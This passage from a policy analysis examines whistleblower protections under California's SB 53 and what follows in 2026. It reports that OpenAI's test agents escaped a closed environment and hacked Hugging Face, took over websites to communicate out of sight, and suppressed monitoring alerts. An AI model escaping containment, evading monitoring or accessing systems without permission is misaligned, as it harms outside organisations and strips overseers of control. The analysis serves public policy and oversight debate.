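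The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large frontier developers. That is very little for a company with revenue in the billions, but the state can seek the penalty even if no one has been injured. If a law like this had covered GPT-4o in May 2024, and if the concerns Toner described to the Senate were right, OpenAI could have faced a fine for releasing the model without carrying out the safety steps in its published plan.

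### The whistleblower protections step by step

**Who qualifies.** The strongest protection is for a "covered employee". The California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property
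- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's whistleblower protections clearly cover a biologist at OpenAI who tests whether models can help with pathogens and clearly don't cover a salesperson, but many employees fall in between. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone working on information security, while a narrow one could cover only part of a safety team. Saunders, who ran a team studying how models work internally, and Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, might each have had to argue in court that they were covered. Like SB 1047, the law does not mention former employees.

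To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the law's publication, honesty and reporting rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that stems from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

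The second of these leaves a large gap. If a criminal directs a model through an attack on a power grid, a human is overseeing the model, so the danger probably doesn't count. SB 1047 would have covered some attacks like this.

SB 53 fixes the drafting problem that might have stopped workers from reporting smaller models under SB 1047. Its whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can report a dangerous model that is below the computing threshold.

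SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It still does not protect reports to newspapers or independent experts. A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents the protected reports, or punish an employee for making them. But agreements not to criticise the company in public remain legal, so SB 53 does not require OpenAI to keep its promise to stop using non-disparagement terms.

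The public will learn less from a complaint than it might have under SB 1047, which let officials publish individual complaints. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must instead publish an annual summary that does not identify anyone.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report dangers and violations internally and anonymously. The channel closely follows the one in SB 1047, with the same good-faith standard, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 improves on SB 1047 by also banning retaliation for reports to managers, which SB 1047's own clauses did not cover. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If the company works out who complained, an employee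 who was honest but had weak grounds may have no claim.

Suppose the biologist reported to the Attorney General and OpenAI then dismissed them. As under section 1102.5, the biologist would first have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could halt the dismissal while the case continued, and the order would stay in force even if OpenAI appealed. In deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. If the biologist won, the court could also make OpenAI pay their legal fees.

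These rules apply even if the danger broke no law. It was unclear whether a worker who reported such a danger would have benefited from a similar burden of proof under SB 1047.

The law is less clear about what money the employee could recover. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) notes that it does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a successful employee would be entitled to damages. SB 53 also leaves remedies under other California laws in place, so the employee could probably rely on those too. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial amount for a company with revenue over $500 million.

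### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; other employees can report violations under general law |
| Reportable matters | Breaches of the bill's safety rules; models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Violations of the law; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
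| Recipients | Attorney General and Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate |
| Duties on release | Test the model, take reasonable care over safeguards, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report; large developers must also follow their own framework |
| Liability | Main fines of up to 10% of the cost of training computing power, or 30% for a repeat, after harm or in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, with or without harm; no new liability for damage that models cause |
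| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |

Most of the duties that SB 53 dropped, such as the release ban and the shutdown capability, were those that had the least support in OpenAI's record. The loss of the audits is more serious, because without them the state depends heavily on employees to learn whether a company is following its plan.

### Do too few workers qualify?

Luskin objects that the definition of a covered employee excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff whose work doesn't directly address critical incidents. She expects companies to exploit every vague phrase in court, and thinks the law will be "all but unusable" for whistleblowers.

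She is right about contractors, and their exclusion is the law's worst omission. Outside testers are among the people most likely to discover a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report it. The high threshold for a catastrophic risk may also deter people from reporting. A safety researcher can have good reason to think a model is dangerous without being able to estimate whether it would hurt 20 people or 200. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

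But Luskin overstates how much must go wrong before an employee can speak. She writes that concerns should not have to result in such dramatic events to be worth reporting. The list of incidents determines which employees' jobs are covered, and those employees can report a concern before any incident happens. She also leaves out the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, which requires no injury.

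The better defence of SB 53 is that most employees don't need to be covered employees, because any employee can report a violation of law under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Before 2026, section 1102.5 was of little use to AI workers because hardly any law governed what they were worried about. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, mislead the public about it, or hide a critical incident. It also states that employees who are not covered keep their right to report these violations.

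Under SB 53, if a large developer's framework promises outside biological testing before every major release and the company skips the tests to meet a deadline, a salesperson who finds out can report it to the Attorney General. The company may not retaliate. In 2024, the company would only have broken a voluntary promise.

This answers much of the Right to Warn letter's complaint that ordinary whistleblower law did not reach AI risks, but the protection depends on what companies write in their frameworks. A vague framework is hard to violate, and a company that expects its staff to report violations has a reason to keep it vague. Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to products would still not describe a violation. If a company has followed its framework and been honest about it, an employee outside the safety teams who believes a model is catastrophically dangerous has no clear protection.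 Contractors don't benefit either, because section 1102.5 covers only employees.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed the protections, writing that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for one industry when existing law already covered AI safety. They cited a rule protecting people who report unsafe working conditions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud that they said also covers dangers to public health. That was not a good answer to the insiders' complaint, since a model may endanger people far from the office without any fraud. The groups' objection to the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was stronger, because researchers often disagree about what is risky and the phrase leaves room for argument. Luskin also worries about the vagueness, but she fears it will help the companies.

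Even when the law protects a whistleblower, their report may not lead to any action. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course. Neither office can do much with a technical warning without staff who understand it. Kokotajlo had wanted someone with relevant expertise to check such warnings, but SB 53 creates no body to do that.

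### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. As Luskin describes it, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who in good faith report an AI security vulnerability or a violation. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law or that a certain number of people might die. The bill would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration, which SB 53 allows.

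The bill would therefore fill the main gaps in California's law. It would cover people who speak out after resigning, as Saunders and Kokotajlo did, and outside testers, whose coverage Wiener removed from SB 53 in 2025.

The federal bill does not appear to have become law by October 2026. Until Congress acts, an AI worker's protection depends largely on which state's law governs the job.

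## 2026: new incidents and OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by February a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company. (An agent is a program in which a model carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, and in November California sued OpenAI. These events are much better evidence for Saunders and Kokotajlo's argument than what they had in 2024. But in the worst incident OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents were doing, and whistleblower protection can't help much if nobody at the company knows about the problem.

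### The first complaint under SB 53

The watchdog group, the Midas Project, made its accusation after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

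OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and so had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

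OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release, as SB 53 would have allowed.

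Anthropic had warned legislators about this kind of dispute in July 2024. The Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise that year, but under SB 53 a violation in 2026 could cost the company up to $1 million. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The group made its case from published documents and did not need an insider. It is hard to tell whether insiders have used the law, because their reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first summary is not due until 2027.

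### Who knew about the agents, and when

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

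Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had stopped the attack and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) cited a Reuters article whose sources said that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week.

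This was mainly a failure of monitoring, because OpenAI's own staff apparently did not know what was happening. Saunders and Kokotajlo had made a different criticism in 2024, that OpenAI kept outsiders from learning what its staff knew.

Another incident fits their argument much better. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Reuters reported, in an article that The Business Times republished as *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that company officials learned of this weeks before it became public and kept it quiet. It also found that the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites to communicate without permission. The Right to Warn signatories had described this situation, in which employees know about a danger that the public and the authorities do not, although a company may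 have good reasons to wait while it investigates or fixes a weakness.

In late September, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. By November, California was alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state's complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

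### Whether the law required earlier notice

Politico reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That is probably right, because under SB 53 loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A lawyer could argue that the attack falls under the clause on deception by a model, which requires no injury, but would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

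SB 1047 might have done better, if the models were large enough for it to cover. An unplanned cyberattack on a real company would probably have fallen under its 72-hour reporting rule, which did not require that anyone be hurt. The bill's duties also began before training, whereas many of SB 53's begin when a company releases a model.

Still, a reporting deadline does little good until the company knows about the incident. And under SB 1047, OpenAI would have reported to the Attorney General, who might not have told Hugging Face.

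On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. In September it also backed a requirement to notify victims promptly in writing when a model under development gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

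This proposal went further than SB 1047 on notifying victims. The company would still decide whether access was "material" and how soon is "prompt", and it would have to notify the victim but not necessarily the public.

### The voluntary pause and the published reports

After the July attack, OpenAI took several steps that no law required. It shut down the experimental model involved and, for two weeks, paused part of the training of models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. It also published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and said it had notified the organisations affected.

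In 2024 critics doubted that OpenAI would accept a costly delay for safety. It has since accepted one, which is evidence against the argument from conduct. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not necessarily unusually careless, though the 2024 letter might lead readers to think so.

But Hugging Face had already found the attack and reported it to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. The German website incident is a better test of voluntary disclosure because the public did not yet know about it, and OpenAI officials reportedly said nothing for weeks.

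A pause by one company is also hard to sustain if its rivals keep going. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee said that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether anyone thought "xAI would ever slow down voluntarily". Harris had made the same point to the Senate in 2024 with his story about Facebook and TikTok.

### California's lawsuit

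California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, general laws that apply to many kinds of business. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

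Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Leike wrote something very similar when he resigned in May 2024. No court has yet ruled on the evidence for the state's allegation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

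Bonta wants a court to order secure test environments and proper monitoring. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he is also asking for $2,500 per violation and any profits from the practices he calls risky.

Opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably cite this lawsuit as a sign that the state already had the powers it needed. If Bonta wins, he will have applied general consumer and nuisance law to an AI company's internal testing without needing a special statute. But he sued four months after the attack, and his office says it still does not know the scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages, according to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and relayed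 in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand OpenAI's full safety protocol and its auditors' reports before anything went wrong. Without those documents, he depends more on insiders. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and SB 53 makes it somewhat safer for OpenAI's safety staff to do so.

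Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns, The Next Web reported in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state may be looking for witnesses, but employees who complained in confidence might not want to become witnesses, and others may keep quiet if they expect a subpoena to expose them. This is a good reason to have the kind of anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires, because the company wouldn't know the names of the people who used it.

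### Did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI began to revise its public position before the July attack. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal framework built on what state laws had in common. In July its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, explained the strategy, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Under this strategy, states pass closely matching laws, the laws become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually adopts that standard.

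Much of Lehane's July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), resembled Kwon's 2024 letter. Lehane warned of a patchwork of state laws and argued that states should not have to manage significant national security risks. He wanted federal experts, with access to classified systems, to handle the most technical reviews.

The larger change came on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called on Congress to pass mandatory rules based on what models can do, covering only the few companies building the most capable systems. He said states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted.

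| Subject | Kwon's letter, August 2024 | Lehane's posts, July and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate frontier safety | The federal government | The federal government, with states acting until it does |
| State safety laws | Would create a patchwork | Helpful if they match one another |
| Voluntary commitments | Cited in OpenAI's favour | Not enough |
| Outside audits | No objection, but no support | Should be mandatory |
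| Whistleblower protection | Not mentioned | Should be part of federal law |

OpenAI therefore still preferred federal rules to state ones, but it had moved most of the way to Wiener's position on what states should do while Congress delayed. It also wanted much stronger federal measures than the three bills Kwon had endorsed. Lehane was asking for common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting.

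Lehane also endorsed four California bills, two of them on outside checks of AI companies. SB 813 sets up a process for the state to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Lehane still preferred that the federal government require such assessments, but thought California could help establish the rules.

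His endorsement came after the legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four, according to a report that NDTV republished as *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before.

He was less candid about SB 53, which he listed among the laws OpenAI "has supported". The Next Web reported that the company supported it only after Newsom had signed it. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's behaviour at the time, found a similar claim in the August post "a little funny". However, OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom never named SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) therefore called the later support a change of emphasis, since OpenAI had no documented opposition to withdraw.

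Saunders and Kokotajlo wanted binding rules because they did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises. Lehane had also come to want them, but because models had improved quickly and no single company could manage the risk. He gave the "recent jump in capabilities" as the reason for reconsidering the California bills. He did not say that OpenAI's promises had failed. He came closest when he proposed written notice to hacking victims, which is hard to explain except as a response to what OpenAI's own agents had done.

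Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was unimpressed by the industry's change of position. He wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails", and noted that some of them had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

Twenty days after Lehane's September post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies signed new voluntary safety standards at the White House, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI could sign the standards and still want a law, but the government was again relying on the kind of promise that Lehane had just called inadequate.

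### Audits and the kill switch return

Illinois's law, SB 315, revives a version of the outside audit that California dropped after SB 1047. In July, Lehane described the law as requiring independent verification of companies' key disclosures. He called audits an essential element of a national standard, and OpenAI also backed an audit requirement in a pending Massachusetts bill.

An auditor who verifies disclosures can catch a company that claims to have run a test it didn't run. This would help with the problem Saunders and Kokotajlo raised in 2024, when outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was following its plan. Auditing may do less about a weak plan or an incident the company has failed to notice.

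Someone also has to decide what a good audit is and who may carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June blueprint on these grounds, writing that it reads as a list of obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites", and included third-party audits among the requirements with this problem. SB 813 and AB 1405 partly fill this gap in California by setting rules for assessors and auditors, but as Lehane described them, neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

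Newsom has also returned to the shutdown requirement that opponents of SB 1047 called a "kill switch". In September he signed an executive order that calls for research into a kill switch for rogue AI agents. The 2026 incidents give some support to the requirement, unlike those of 2022 to 2024. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents may have been easy to shut down once somebody noticed them, so the case for better monitoring is stronger. But a company that loses track of its agents also needs a quick way to stop them.

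### Pacing the Frontier and the sponsors' statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AI company employees published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, about ten times as many as had supported SB 1047 in September 2024. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

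The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development deliberately. They were mainly worried that AI systems would start to design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option.

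The 2024 statement backed a bill that would have placed legal duties on AI companies, and some of its signatories were contradicting their employer. *Pacing the Frontier* named no bill and imposed no duties. Signing was also much easier for an OpenAI researcher when the chief scientist had signed too. The larger number of signatories is therefore weak evidence that more employees would have supported SB 1047.

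It is better evidence about competition. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the labs wanted a neutral party to verify that they were all following the same rules. The claim that commercial pressure would grow was only a prediction in 2024, but by 2026 the leaders of several companies were asking for help with that pressure.

On 3 September the lead sponsors of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with third parties able to verify compliance (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought coordinated efforts to set the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

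Wiener was one of the five legislators who signed, even though the proposal asked companies for another voluntary commitment and he had complained after the 2024 veto that such commitments were unenforceable. The sponsors explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and said they did not see the agreement as a replacement for laws. Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, their proposal would require the companies to agree on common terms and let outsiders check them. But a company that broke the agreement would face no legal penalty unless a legislature added one.
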